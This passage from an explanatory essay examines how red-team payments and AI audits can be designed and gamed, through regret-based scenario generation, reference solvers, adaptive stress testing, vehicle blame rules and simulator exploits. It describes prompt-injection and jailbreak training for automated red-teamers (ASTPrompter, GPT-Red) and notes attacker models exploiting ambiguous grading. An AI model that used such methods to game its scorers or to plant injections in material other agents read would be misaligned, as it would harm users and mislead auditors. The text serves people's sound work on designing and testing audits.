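### Mazes and a hopping robot

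In the maze experiments, the adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. The agent could see only a 5-by-5 patch in front of it. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a minimax adversary and with random placement. They tracked the shortest route from start to goal in the generated mazes, counting it as zero if there was none. Only PAIRED kept lengthening this route as training went on.

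They then tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed:

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Random environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from five training runs with ten attempts each. The figures show what the protagonist learned, so they are only indirect evidence about the payment rule. The zeros for random environments also depend heavily on the 2020 set-up. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), agents trained on random mazes with newer code solved a Labyrinth level 51% of the time and three standard mazes 85% to 99% of the time. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that random mazes are better practice than the 2020 table implies. The route lengths are better evidence that regret payment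 discourages impossible tasks.

Dennis and colleagues also ran an experiment with the *hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot. The adversary applied extra twisting forces to the robot's joints. The researchers capped these forces at a tenth of the robot's own strength and raised the cap to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. From then on, the minimax adversary could make hopping impossible, and it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary could apply the same forces, but it earned nothing when the antagonist also fell over, and the task stayed feasible. Agents trained with PAIRED also coped better with changes in mass and friction.

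Regret payment can fail at the start, though. In another version of the maze game, the adversary filled in the grid cell by cell and could put walls anywhere. The agents it trained solved mazes with an average route of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary produced mostly impossible mazes. Both solvers fail on an impossible maze, so the payment is zero and the adversary has nothing to learn from. A sponsor using an AI red team would have to start it on a space where random scenarios are often feasible.

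### Weak reference solvers

A regret payment of zero can mean that the scenario is impossible or that the reference solver isn't good enough to avoid the failure. Suppose the company's reference van uses the same faulty fog filter as the van under test, and both hit a pedestrian. The tester then earns nothing for finding a fault that could kill someone.

*Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in training. If neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can do a task, the difference in their scores is zero and the adversary gets no signal to try something easier. If the antagonist stops improving, the protagonist only has to catch up with it. Dennis and colleagues had proved that when the three agents reach an equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist don't coordinate, the protagonist does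 at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. This ensures good performance only if the antagonist performs well.

Finding a reference solver is a serious problem for a developer auditing its best model, because the developer may have nothing better to compare the model with. However, the solver has to be better only in the submitted scenario. An older model, a person, or the same model with more time may pass a test that the newest model fails.

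A sponsor can also use several solvers. If five solvers each have a 30% chance of passing a solvable scenario and fail independently, at least one will pass 83% of the time. Solvers that share training data or components tend to fail together, so using five similar ones would help much less.

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, used a pool of two agents and treated the higher scorer as the antagonist. The adversary's reward was the higher score minus the average of the two. The 2022 version extended this to a larger population and reported a success rate of about 90% on its hardest web tasks, four times that of the best rival method. But it also added a reward for matching difficulty to the agents' skill, so the result can't be credited to the pool alone. In mazes, Dennis and colleagues found that both kinds of pool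 did worse than a fixed antagonist.

An auditor who copied either formula could pay the red team for a test the system passed. Suppose the system under test passes a scenario with a score of 1 and the other agent fails with 0. The higher score minus the average is 0.5, so the red team would earn money. Rewarding that scenario makes sense in training, where both agents are there to learn. For an audit, the payment should be the best solver's score minus the system's score, or nothing if that is negative.

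PAIRED's use of the antagonist's *best* attempt also lets a red team profit from luck. If anyone can pass a scenario one time in ten by pure luck, the solver will pass at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, while the system's average is 10%. The expected regret is 0.55, worth $550 at the van company's rate, although the solver and the system are equally good. Comparing averages removes this profit, as does rerunning the solver's winning policy with new random seeds.

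Even with a perfect reference solver, testers can game this rule by making tasks longer. Gur and colleagues (2022) consider a chain of N steps in which an agent gets a reward only at the end. Every chain is solvable, so the best score is always 1, and regret is highest when the learner is least likely to finish. The adversary can therefore raise its reward just by adding steps. In an audit, a tester could add fields to a web form until the system makes a mistake that the reference solver avoids. The failure is real, but the sponsor learns little from the fortieth field that it didn't learn from the tenth. A rule limiting task length would prevent most of this.

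### Solvers that know the answer

In PAIRED, the antagonist is allied with the adversary because both receive more reward when regret is high. This did no harm in the experiments because the antagonist had the same view of the maze as the protagonist and had the same forces applied to its joints. In an audit, a red team that supplies the reference solver could give it the answer.

A room has two identical doors, with a prize behind one of them. Opening the right door scores 1 and opening the wrong one scores −1. The red team hides the prize on the left and tells its solver, which scores 1. A system that guesses scores 0 on average, so the regret is 1, as large as if the system had a real fault.

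A sponsor can run the solver, give it only what the system sees, and block messages from the red team. But the problem can arise without secret help, because regret compares the system with the best policy *for that scenario*. If the prize in a room is on the left, the best policy is to open the left door, and a solver trained only in that room will have learned to do that without being told.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call the result *irreducible regret* in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. If the system opens the left door with probability q, its regret is 2 − 2q when the prize is on the left and 2q when it is on the right. The average is 1 for any q, so a red team that submits both rooms equally often earns that amount on average from any system, including a perfect one.

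This was enough to ruin training in their experiments. One adversary could choose between ordinary mazes, where regret was at most 0.9, and T-shaped mazes with the goal hidden in one of two arms, where regret was 1. A method that replays the levels with the highest regret trained almost entirely on the T-shaped mazes, and its agents did badly on ordinary mazes.

Another test had 64 levers, one of them correct. The adversary could show the agent which lever was correct or hide it. Hiding it multiplied the reward by ten, so a correct pull scored 10 and a wrong one −10. An agent that guessed averaged about −9.7, a regret of 19.7, while regret could never exceed 2 when the answer was visible. The replay method trained its agents almost entirely on hidden answers. They guessed right about one time in 64, which is the best possible result when the answer is hidden, but they also failed when it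 was visible.

Beukman and colleagues designed these cases to show the problem, which they say hasn't been major in many earlier benchmarks. They suggest this is partly because existing methods measure regret imperfectly. A sponsor can't rely on that, because its red team will look for such cases on purpose. Audits of AI agents offer many of them. For example, a tester could ask an agent to choose between two suppliers, one of them fraudulent, when nothing in the documents shows which.

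Their own method, ReMiDi, first lets the adversary find the levels with the highest regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour there, excludes levels that the agent can't tell apart from those, and repeats the process on the rest. With the levers, its agents guessed when they had to and were always right when they could see the answer. Using ReMiDi requires knowing which levels look alike to the agent, which is easy to calculate in a small maze but much harder for a conversation or a city street.

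For payouts, there is a more direct repair. The sponsor can compare the system with the best *single* policy across all the scenarios that look the same:

(best average score of any one policy across the look-alikes) − (the system's average score across them).

With two equally likely rooms, both averages are 0 and the red team gets nothing. But if the prize is on the left 99 times in 100 and the system has had a chance to learn this, opening the right-hand door is a mistake, and the red team gets paid for it.

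Nobody can compute that best average for a real audit, but a sponsor can approximate it by changing the hidden fact and rerunning everything. If the prize moves to the right and the reference solver still opens the left door, the solver was relying on something the system couldn't see. This check detects both a dishonest solver and one that has merely memorized the room.

### A threshold for feasibility

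Regret can also be positive in an impossible scenario because some ways of failing score better than others. In the Lava World example from *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), an agent stands on a small platform surrounded by lava and has 20 steps to find a goal that it can't see. It loses a point for each step of searching. If it steps into the lava, the episode ends and it loses 15 points, even if the goal is there.

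The adversary chooses where to put the goal, and may put it in the lava. The best an agent can then do is jump in at once and lose about 15 points, while an agent that searches the platform for all 20 steps loses 20. The regret is about 5 points, although neither agent could have succeeded. This violates the PAIRED theorem's condition that failures must differ in score by less than the gap between failure and success.

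Lanier and colleagues propose FARR, a method that checks feasibility separately. They call an environment *λ-feasible* if the best policy for it has an expected score of at least λ, a threshold the designer chooses. The adversary receives the ordinary minimax reward for submitting a feasible environment and a large penalty for submitting an infeasible one.

In Lava World they set λ at −10, which ruled out every goal in the lava. They then compared the methods by their agents' worst scores on the feasible goals. Minimax training failed because the adversary always put the goal in the lava, so the agent learned to jump in immediately. The agent learned the same behavior under random placement, since most of the possible positions were in lava. The regret adversary chose mostly reachable goals but also some in lava, and its agent's worst score was still below that of FARR's agent, which had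 the best. FARR also did well across three simulated walking robots with three thresholds each, although regret or random training was sometimes about as good.

A van company could require the reference solver to pass in at least 80% of runs, and then pay only for the van's failures. The tester would earn $700 for the fog scenario. If the solver passed only half the time, the tester would get nothing, even if the van never passed. The threshold therefore excludes some real differences between the van and the solver, but it makes it clearer whether the test was fair.

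The penalty is less useful with human testers, because they can choose not to submit. FARR's adversary has to submit something every round, so it must be rewarded less for an infeasible environment than for any feasible one. Paying a human tester nothing for an impossible scenario is enough to make it unprofitable if it takes any time or money to prepare, and it doesn't drive away honest testers as fines would.

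FARR also needs a good solver. It estimates feasibility by training a separate agent for each environment, so the agent can learn hidden facts about that environment. To check their results on the walking robots, Lanier and colleagues divided the adversary's options into a grid of 121 settings and trained seven agents on each, or 847 training runs per robot, which is more than a sponsor could do for every submission.

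### Levels that nobody has solved

Mead and colleagues published a rule in January 2026 that takes much less computation. If the agent in training has never solved a level, they call the level *approximately unsolvable* and score it at zero. They needed the rule because they estimate regret using the agent's own predictions of its future score. When those predictions are too high, an impossible level can look promising.

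The rule requires no second solver, because the system's own successes show that a level is feasible. In training, skipping a level that the agent always fails does little harm, since the agent can return to it later. An audit can't use the rule in this form, because it would pay nothing for the most consistent failures, which are the easiest to reproduce. If a van hits the pedestrian in the fog every time, it has never solved the scenario, so the tester would get nothing, even though the tester would be paid if the van hit her half the time.

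The sponsor could count successes by any available solver instead. This would still exclude scenarios that are solvable but very hard. A solver that passes one time in twenty has a 36% chance of failing twenty times in a row. Mead and colleagues also tried their methods on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into storage places. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, so a rule that discards unsolved levels removes many impossible ones. But their test set was 20 hand-designed puzzles, presumably all solvable, and it included some that no method they tried solved.

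Treating such a scenario as undecided would be fairer than treating it as impossible. The sponsor can keep the submission on file and pay if a later solver passes the scenario or the tester shows how to pass it.

### Making the red team supply a solution

A sponsor could ask for that demonstration from the start. The tester would submit the scenario with a recorded solution, and the sponsor would replay the solution before paying. A tester who submitted the scenario with the pedestrian at five metres couldn't produce a recording in which the van misses her.

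The idea has a precedent in *asymmetric self-play*, a training method that Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017. Gur and colleagues describe it in their 2021 paper as one agent demonstrating a series of actions that a second agent has to learn to repeat. Dennis and colleagues explain that the demonstrator looks for the simplest task that the learner can't yet do. The task must be possible, since the demonstrator has just done it. However, the two agents play in one fixed environment, so applying the method to red teams that build their own scenarios extends it.

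Requiring a solution moves most of the cost from the sponsor to the tester. The sponsor replays one recording and doesn't need a solver as good as its best system. The tester has to prepare a solution for each failure found, at a cost of d. An honest scenario then earns the tester p(R − d) − c on average, where R is the payment, p the chance of exposing a failure and c the cost of making the scenario. With R = $1,000, p = 1/50 and d = $200, the average before subtracting c falls from $20 to $16. The sponsor may have to raise R to keep honest testers.

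For many safety tests of language models, d will be small because it's easy to write a harmless answer or to show an agent stopping before it deletes a file. But it can be too easy if the solution only has to avoid harm, since a van can avoid collisions by staying in the depot and a chatbot can avoid dangerous answers by refusing every request. The solution therefore has to meet all the demands of the scenario, including any useful work required.

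A recording of a tester completing a task also doesn't prove that a solver without advance knowledge could complete it. The tester knows what is going to happen and can brake for a pedestrian before she comes into view, or open the left door because the prize is there. Every problem in SWE-bench came with a working fix, even the dozens that OpenAI's audit judged close to impossible to solve from the description alone.

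So where possible, a sponsor should ask for a policy, either a program or written instructions for a person, and not just a list of actions. The sponsor can then run that policy with the system's own sensors, tools and time limit, and change the hidden facts between runs. A program that always opens the left door will be wrong half the time. One that slows down beside parked cars will pass whether or not a pedestrian steps out, which shows that the van could have done the same.

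## Scenarios outside the agreed rules of the test

A scenario can be solvable and still be of little use to the sponsor. Suppose a tester has a man on stilts walk backwards across a city street in a hailstorm. The reference van stops for him and the van under test doesn't, so the regret payment is high, even though the company's vans are very unlikely to encounter this on the road. Or suppose the tester makes the van crash by overwriting its map, which only the company's engineers can do. A reference van that relies more on its cameras avoids the crash, so the tester is paid again.

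### Possibility, likelihood and blame

It is tempting to reject both scenarios as unrealistic, but that word covers three questions with separate answers.

| Scenario | Could it happen? | How likely is it? | Is the van to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs out from behind a parked car, too close for a slow and careful driver to stop | yes | it happens every year | no |
| A kangaroo stands in a city street 60 metres ahead, and the van doesn't brake | yes | almost never | yes |
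| A stranger rewrites a map that only engineers can edit | not without an engineer's access | depends on how well the company guards that access | perhaps, if it ignored its cameras |

The first question concerns the laws of physics and, for a deliberate attack, the attacker's powers. The second requires an estimate of how often something happens. Christiano's plausibility condition does not separate these two questions. The third requires a standard of behaviour, usually lower than the best achievable. A van with instant reflexes might avoid a child whom any careful human driver would have hit, so a van that hits the child can be blameless even though the scenario is feasible.

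### A search for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance systems, addresses the second question. In a fuller account, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain that they look for the *most likely* failure because a search can almost always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment.

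*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop. At each time step, a learning program chooses what the environment does next, such as how a pedestrian moves or how much noise the sensors pick up. The simulator carries out that choice and lets the system under test respond. It then returns the likelihood of the choice and whether a failure has occurred. In Lee and colleagues' version, the reward for choosing disturbance x in state s is

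- R_E if the run has ended in a failure;
- −d if the run has ended without one, where d measures how far it was from a failure;
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability (or probability density) of the disturbance.

The reward uses the logarithm of each step's probability because the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of that product, so a program that maximises its total reward also finds the most likely run that ends in failure. R_E can be any non-negative constant, and *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes that it is generally zero.

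Take two collisions with the van, each lasting five seconds, with one disturbance per second and invented probabilities. In the first, a pedestrian walks along in the fog. Four of her movements are ordinary, with a probability of 0.5 each, and then she steps off the kerb without looking, with a probability of 0.01. In the second, a pedestrian changes direction every second to stay in front of the van, and each change has a probability of 0.01. With R_E = 0 and natural logarithms, the rewards are

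- fog: 4 × log 0.5 + log 0.01 ≈ −7.4;
- dodging pedestrian: 5 × log 0.01 ≈ −23.0.

The fog collision is about six million times as likely as the other one, and the program ranks it higher. A sponsor who paid per collision would pay the same amount for each.

If the penalty for missing is too small, the program would learn to produce near misses instead of collisions. For example, if the pedestrian makes five ordinary movements and the van stops 2 metres from her, the total is 5 × log 0.5 − 2, or about −5.5, which is better than the total for either collision. Lee and colleagues say that the gap between R_E and −d has to be large enough to prevent this. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) subtracts 10,000 plus 1,000 times the remaining distance for any run without a collision.

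A sponsor who used this reward to set payments would also have to control for the length of each scenario. Five more seconds of ordinary walking before the fog collision would make the scenario's calculated probability 32 times lower. The rule that every scenario must begin a fixed time before the failure also solves this problem, because it makes all the runs equally long.

### What the search found in aircraft

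Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

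Many of the failures were still very unlikely. In some, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. Lee and colleagues judged these cases to be even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early warning of nearby traffic that real pilots get. Red-teamers who are paid according to a likelihood score will look for events whose likelihood the model overestimates.

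Red-teamers could also make a failure look more likely than it is by choosing an improbable starting position. The search kept each encounter's starting position fixed, so its likelihood score covered only what happened afterwards. Lee and colleagues describe one failure in which it was unclear how the aircraft had reached their starting positions, or whether they could have. A sponsor can prevent this by choosing the starting positions itself or by including their probability in the score.

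Likelihood also works well with a reference solver. In a *differential* version of the method, the program runs the same encounter with two systems and earns a reward if only the first fails. It still favors likely disturbances. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a failure by ACAS X that the older system, TCAS, avoided. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 in which TCAS failed and ACAS X didn't. All 28 ACAS X failures were rare in practice, which helped the system's developers decide how much they mattered.

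### Rules of responsibility

A collision can be likely without being the vehicle's fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. Corso and colleagues ran a version of this test with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures it returned, the car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian came too close to it.

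To filter out such cases, they turned to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. The rules define a safe distance to whatever is ahead. For a vehicle travelling at speed v₁ behind something moving in the same direction at speed v₂, it is

v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2b′),

or zero if that is negative. Here ρ is the vehicle's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it must then brake, and b′ is the hardest that the other party can brake.

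A situation is dangerous when two vehicles are too close both lengthways and sideways. From then on, each must respond as the rules require, and whichever doesn't is responsible for any collision that follows.

Corso and colleagues set b to 0.7 times gravity and the response time ρ to zero, because their simulated car reacted without delay. With those values, a van travelling at 10 metres per second needs 7.3 metres to be safe from a pedestrian standing in its lane. With a response time of half a second and their limit on acceleration, it needs 13.1 metres. The van is also not at fault for failing to brake during the response time, so the choice of ρ affects which collisions earn a payout. Corso and colleagues warn that industrial users need to choose these settings carefully.

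The researchers then changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken the rules in more than a set fraction of time steps. In a test with one pedestrian, they trained one search program with the old reward and another with the new, and sampled 1,000 runs. With the old reward, the car had done nothing wrong in the most common kind of collision. In a typical case, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. A typical collision happened because sensor noise stopped the car from braking for a pedestrian in front of it.

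This is good evidence that a blame rule can redirect a search, although it comes from one simple crossing. Corso and colleagues used only some of the RSS rules, which apply only once a collision is close. A van that drives past a row of parked cars at 54 km/h and brakes hard when someone steps out has obeyed those rules, even if it should have slowed down earlier. A tester who showed that the van was driving too fast would not be paid.

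### The careful driver as a reference

A newer approach replays each collision with a model of a good driver at the wheel. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, R157, judges such systems against a "careful and competent" human driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attacking car's path unchanged and replaces the tested vehicle's response with that of a model driver. The model driver serves as a reference solver with a deliberately modest standard. The tested vehicle counts as responsible if the model driver would have avoided the crash.

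Their own scenario generator, CARS, trains an attacking car to approach the tested vehicle in a sustained, physically plausible way. They compared its collisions with those of three other methods in simulated city traffic:

| Method | Collisions that the model driver would have avoided | Time steps in which the attacking car moved implausibly |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
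| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

A sponsor who paid for every STRIVE collision would have spent about 93% of the money on crashes that the careful driver couldn't have avoided either. Xiao and colleagues designed CARS with this criterion in mind, so its lead over methods built to find any collision is unsurprising, and the low figures for those other methods are more useful to a sponsor.

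The result also depends on the choice of model driver. Xiao and colleagues repeated the check with two other models, and attributed 79.7% of the CARS collisions to the vehicle using a Japanese driver model and 97.1% using RSS. The vehicle was at fault under all three models in 73.8% of cases and under none of them in 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, a tester's payment would depend on which model the sponsor had chosen.

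The model drivers can brake but not steer, so they are less reliable where traffic crosses or merges. At roundabouts, the main model classified the vehicle as at fault in only 57.5% of collisions. The study also covers only collisions between vehicles, and Xiao and colleagues say that pedestrians and cyclists would need different rules.

Other tests assign fault differently. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, counts any contact with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users as the vehicle's fault. Under that rule, a tester would earn $1,000 for the pedestrian who walked into the side of the passing car, but nothing under the RSS rules. Either rule is defensible, but testers need to know which one applies before they start.

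No regulation defines a careful and competent chatbot, so a sponsor that extended blame rules to language models would have to write its own standard, such as that an agent must never follow instructions in a web page it was asked to summarise.

### Likelihood in language models

Likelihood is easier to carry over. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, train an attacker model to continue an ordinary conversation in a way that leads a second model to produce unsafe text. The reward is

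αR(s′) + ζR(a, s′) + γ log p(a | s)/len(a).

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the attacker's text and s′ is the reply. R is a safety classifier's estimate that text is unsafe, and p(a | s) is the probability that the model under attack would have written a itself. Dividing by the length of a stops long prompts from looking improbable just because they are long. The weights α, ζ and γ set the importance of each part.

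Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this attacker got unsafe replies 39% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the best of the other methods. Its text was only slightly less predictable than what an untrained copy of the model wrote. Reducing γ made the attacks more successful but less natural. These results come from one training run per setting and from models without the safety training that a commercial chatbot gets, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work on one.

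The comparison reveals a problem with the measure. It included attack prompts written by people, and the model assigned their tokens (words or pieces of words) about a third of the probability, on average, that it assigned to tokens of its own text. A payment based on this score would penalize those prompts as unnatural, even though people wrote them. To estimate what users are likely to type, a sponsor would need a model of its users.

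Even a perfect model of ordinary users would mislead a sponsor worried about deliberate attacks, because attackers look for weaknesses. A failure that needs a rare accident, such as a hailstorm, will be rare. But a criminal who learns that one strange sentence makes an agent hand over its owner's files will send that sentence every day. An attack therefore matters if an outsider could carry it out, however rarely ordinary users would trigger the same failure.

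### GPT-Red's rules for a valid attack

OpenAI's automated red-teamer relies on rules of that kind. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained mainly to find *prompt injections*, instructions meant to turn an AI agent against its user and planted in material the agent reads. They note that an attacker model can cheat by editing parts of the agent's run that no real adversary could reach.

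They prevent this mainly by fixing the place of the attack in advance. GPT-Red may change one response from a tool, such as one search result or the body of one e-mail, or a small set of unprivileged files. It may not touch the files that hold the user's own standing instructions. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, a defending model, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack.
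2. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender, then submits one.
3. A mixture of ordinary programs and language models checks that the attack is valid. Some checks require it to match the format of the tool's normal output or to stay within a length limit.
4. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts a valid attack in the chosen place and lets the defender continue.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing its original task.

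Some rules also keep the defender's task possible. When GPT-Red replaces an image that the defender needs, the new image must preserve the facts required to answer the user's question. Otherwise the attacker could make the defender fail at its task by removing the answer.

For jailbreaks, the reward measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. This allows a different kind of cheating, so Wallace and colleagues added two filters. The first rejects requests that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the reply would tell the user nothing materially new. The second rejects requests that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

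GPT-Red has help that an outsider would usually lack. It can query the defender repeatedly and sometimes has access to the defender's whole run, including the probabilities of its words. This is reasonable as long as GPT-Red uses this help only to find the attack. If someone who controls a single web page could deliver the finished attack, the weakness is real, even if an outsider would have taken longer to discover it. An attack that quotes a secret from the defender's run would be different, because an outsider couldn't write it.

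There is little evidence that the checks work. Wallace and colleagues say they assessed them "qualitatively" and found them highly effective, but they don't report how often the checks accept invalid attacks or reject valid ones. They also note in their appendix that attacker models commonly exploited ambiguous cases in the automatic grading of some simpler tasks. A sponsor paying real money should have people review a random sample of both accepted and rejected attacks, and publish the error rates.

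### The dispute over rare events

Scoring by likelihood can hide the failures that matter most. If payment were proportional to likelihood, a fault that dents a bumper once in 100,000 trips would earn a hundred times as much as one that kills somebody once in ten million. Yet a fleet of 10,000 vans making 20 trips a day each would complete 73 million trips a year, and the rarer fault would kill about seven people in that time.

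The estimates are also least reliable for rare events, because there is little data on them. Suppose there is fog 1% of the time, but a model samples the weather independently each second. It would give ten seconds of fog a probability of 10⁻²⁰, when the true figure is close to 1% because fog usually lasts much longer than that. A report of a collision in fog would then earn almost nothing, even if it was the one the company most needed.

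One defence of adaptive stress testing is that it ranks failures by likelihood without discarding the unlikely ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft sent each other conflicting messages, and all three received the same instruction. Lee and colleagues call this case very rare but important, and the developers of both collision-avoidance systems were working on it. The objection is stronger against a sponsor who refuses to pay for failures below some likelihood cut-off, and against the original reward, which doesn't account for severity. Once a search using that reward has found a failure, it looks only for a likelier one, whether the failure is a scrape or a fatal crash.

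A plausibility filter trained on ordinary conversations may reject a new kind of attack, because the first person to try it will probably write something that doesn't resemble an ordinary conversation. Rules that fix where attacks can be placed can also exclude new attacks, since any attack that arrives by an unlisted route is invalid. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red didn't consider.

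One response is to base payment partly on severity. The work on flight management systems changed the reward to reflect the severity and likelihood of a failure. *CART* (2026), a study of automated red teaming for language models, reports the plain failure rate and a risk score that includes severity and how far the damage would spread. It also warns that the share of tests its search devotes to a type of failure doesn't show how common that failure is in the real world. For the same reason, a sponsor shouldn't estimate likelihood by counting submissions.

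A sponsor could also pay for rare events from a separate fund. The van company might set aside $50,000 a year for failures that are too improbable for the ordinary bounty but could kill someone, and have a panel divide the money according to severity. Each scenario would still have to be possible, and a careful driver would still have to be able to avoid the collision. No published audit appears to have tried this, so we can only guess how well it would work. The fixed budget would cap the company's spending, but there is no limit to the number of improbable scenarios, and testers could flood the panel with variations on the stilt-walker unless it paid only once for each underlying fault.

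The other reply is to fix the rules of access in advance. The sponsor lists what the red team may change and within what limits, and accepts any failure within those limits, however odd it looks. A program can check most of this, and nobody has to estimate how likely people are to write a particular sentence. Fixed rules also protect honest testers from a sponsor who calls a finding unrealistic because it is embarrassing.

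Access rules suit deliberate attacks better than accidents. A limit on each parameter doesn't exclude improbable combinations, so a scenario that combines the hailstorm, the stilts and the backwards walk may still be within bounds. For accidents, the company therefore needs to estimate likelihood for its ordinary bounty and have a separate class for rare but deadly failures. For attacks, it needs access rules and a way to revise them. It could pay a smaller, fixed reward for a convincing demonstration that real attackers have a power the rules left out, such as rewriting the van's map, and then add that power to the rules for later submissions.

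## Failures that exist only in the simulator

A scenario can be solvable and within every agreed limit but still produce a failure that could never happen on a street. A *simulator exploit* is a failure caused by a defect in the simulator or scorer rather than in the system under test. Regret payment doesn't reliably exclude these failures, because the reference solver drives in the same faulty simulator. If a bug throws a motorbike into the road, a solver with quicker reactions may dodge it while the system under test hits it, and the tester then earns money for the difference.

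### Where the fault lies

When the van company's log shows a collision, the fault may be in

- the van: its filter discards faint sensor returns as fog, and will do the same on a real street;
- the simulated world: someone typed the wrong friction for one patch of road, so every vehicle slides there;
- the scorer: the van stops two metres short of the pedestrian, but the program that looks for collisions compares the van's new position with an old position of hers.

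A reported failure can come from the van, the simulator or the scorer. To check whether it comes from the van, the company can ask whether the van would still fail if the simulator and the scorer worked correctly. Failures reported in language-model audits have the same three possible sources: the model, the simulator or the scorer. The 274 attacks that earned credit at the Commonwealth Bank without reaching their goal were scorer errors, whether or not the filters worked.

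### A motorbike passes through a barrier

A simulator advances time in small steps. At each step it moves every object and then checks whether any of them touch. Suppose the company's simulator uses steps of 0.1 seconds and treats a motorbike as a single point. The bike is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), or 3 metres per step, towards a concrete barrier that is 10 metres away and one metre thick. The van's lane is on the other side. The bike has moved 9 metres after three steps and 12 metres after four, which puts it past the barrier. It is never inside the barrier during a check, so the simulator registers no impact and the bike carries on into the van's path.

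With steps of 0.01 seconds, the bike moves 30 centimetres at a time. After 34 steps it is at 10.2 metres, inside the barrier, so it crashes there and no longer hits the van.

The bike can skip the barrier only if it travels further in one step than the barrier is thick, so at this speed any step shorter than 1/30 of a second is safe. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the bike gets through from two thirds of starting positions, and halving the step to 0.05 seconds still lets it through from one third. Better simulators avoid the problem by checking the whole path between two positions.

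The trick is not visible in the parameter file, because the speed, the barrier and the starting position are all within the permitted limits. A tester who has learned it can repeat it by putting a barrier beside any road.

The collision may still be useful. Suppose the bike stays in plain view for three seconds after coming through the barrier, and the van never brakes. The van would presumably also fail to brake for a bike that came through a real gap. The tester can open a gap in the simulated barrier and submit the scenario again. If the van still doesn't brake, the finding no longer depends on the bug, and the company should pay for it in full.

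### When a language model plays the customer or the bank

Audits of AI agents often use a second language model as the simulator, which may play a customer or imitate a tool such as an order database. Its outputs can contradict details it gave earlier about the simulated world.

Suppose a model imitating a bank's account tool reports a $500 balance, and the agent under test approves a $300 payment. On the next call, the tool reports that the balance before the payment was $50, and the scorer marks the agent down for overdrawing the account. A reference solver that happened to check the balance twice might have seen the lower figure and refused the payment, so a regret payment could reward the tester for the simulator's mistake.

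The sponsor can treat contradictions from simulated tools as simulator defects, because a working account database doesn't change its past balances. Real customers do contradict themselves, for example by saying that they ordered a blue coat and later that it was green, and a good agent asks which is right. Contradictions from simulated users may therefore be fair tests, provided that the scorer doesn't assume one of the two versions without telling the agent.

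The sponsor can prevent many of these contradictions by keeping the facts in an ordinary program. A ledger holds the balance and subtracts each payment, and the language model writes only the words around the numbers. A second program can then compare every figure in the reply with the ledger.

### Lessons from digital evolution

Automated searches found and exploited simulator bugs long before anyone trained language models to attack each other. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories, chosen from 90 submissions, from researchers who breed programs by copying them, changing the copies at random and keeping the best. Because the stories were selected, they show that such searches find loopholes but not how often. Most of these searches looked for high scores, but a red team can use the same methods to look for low scores and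 will meet the same bugs.

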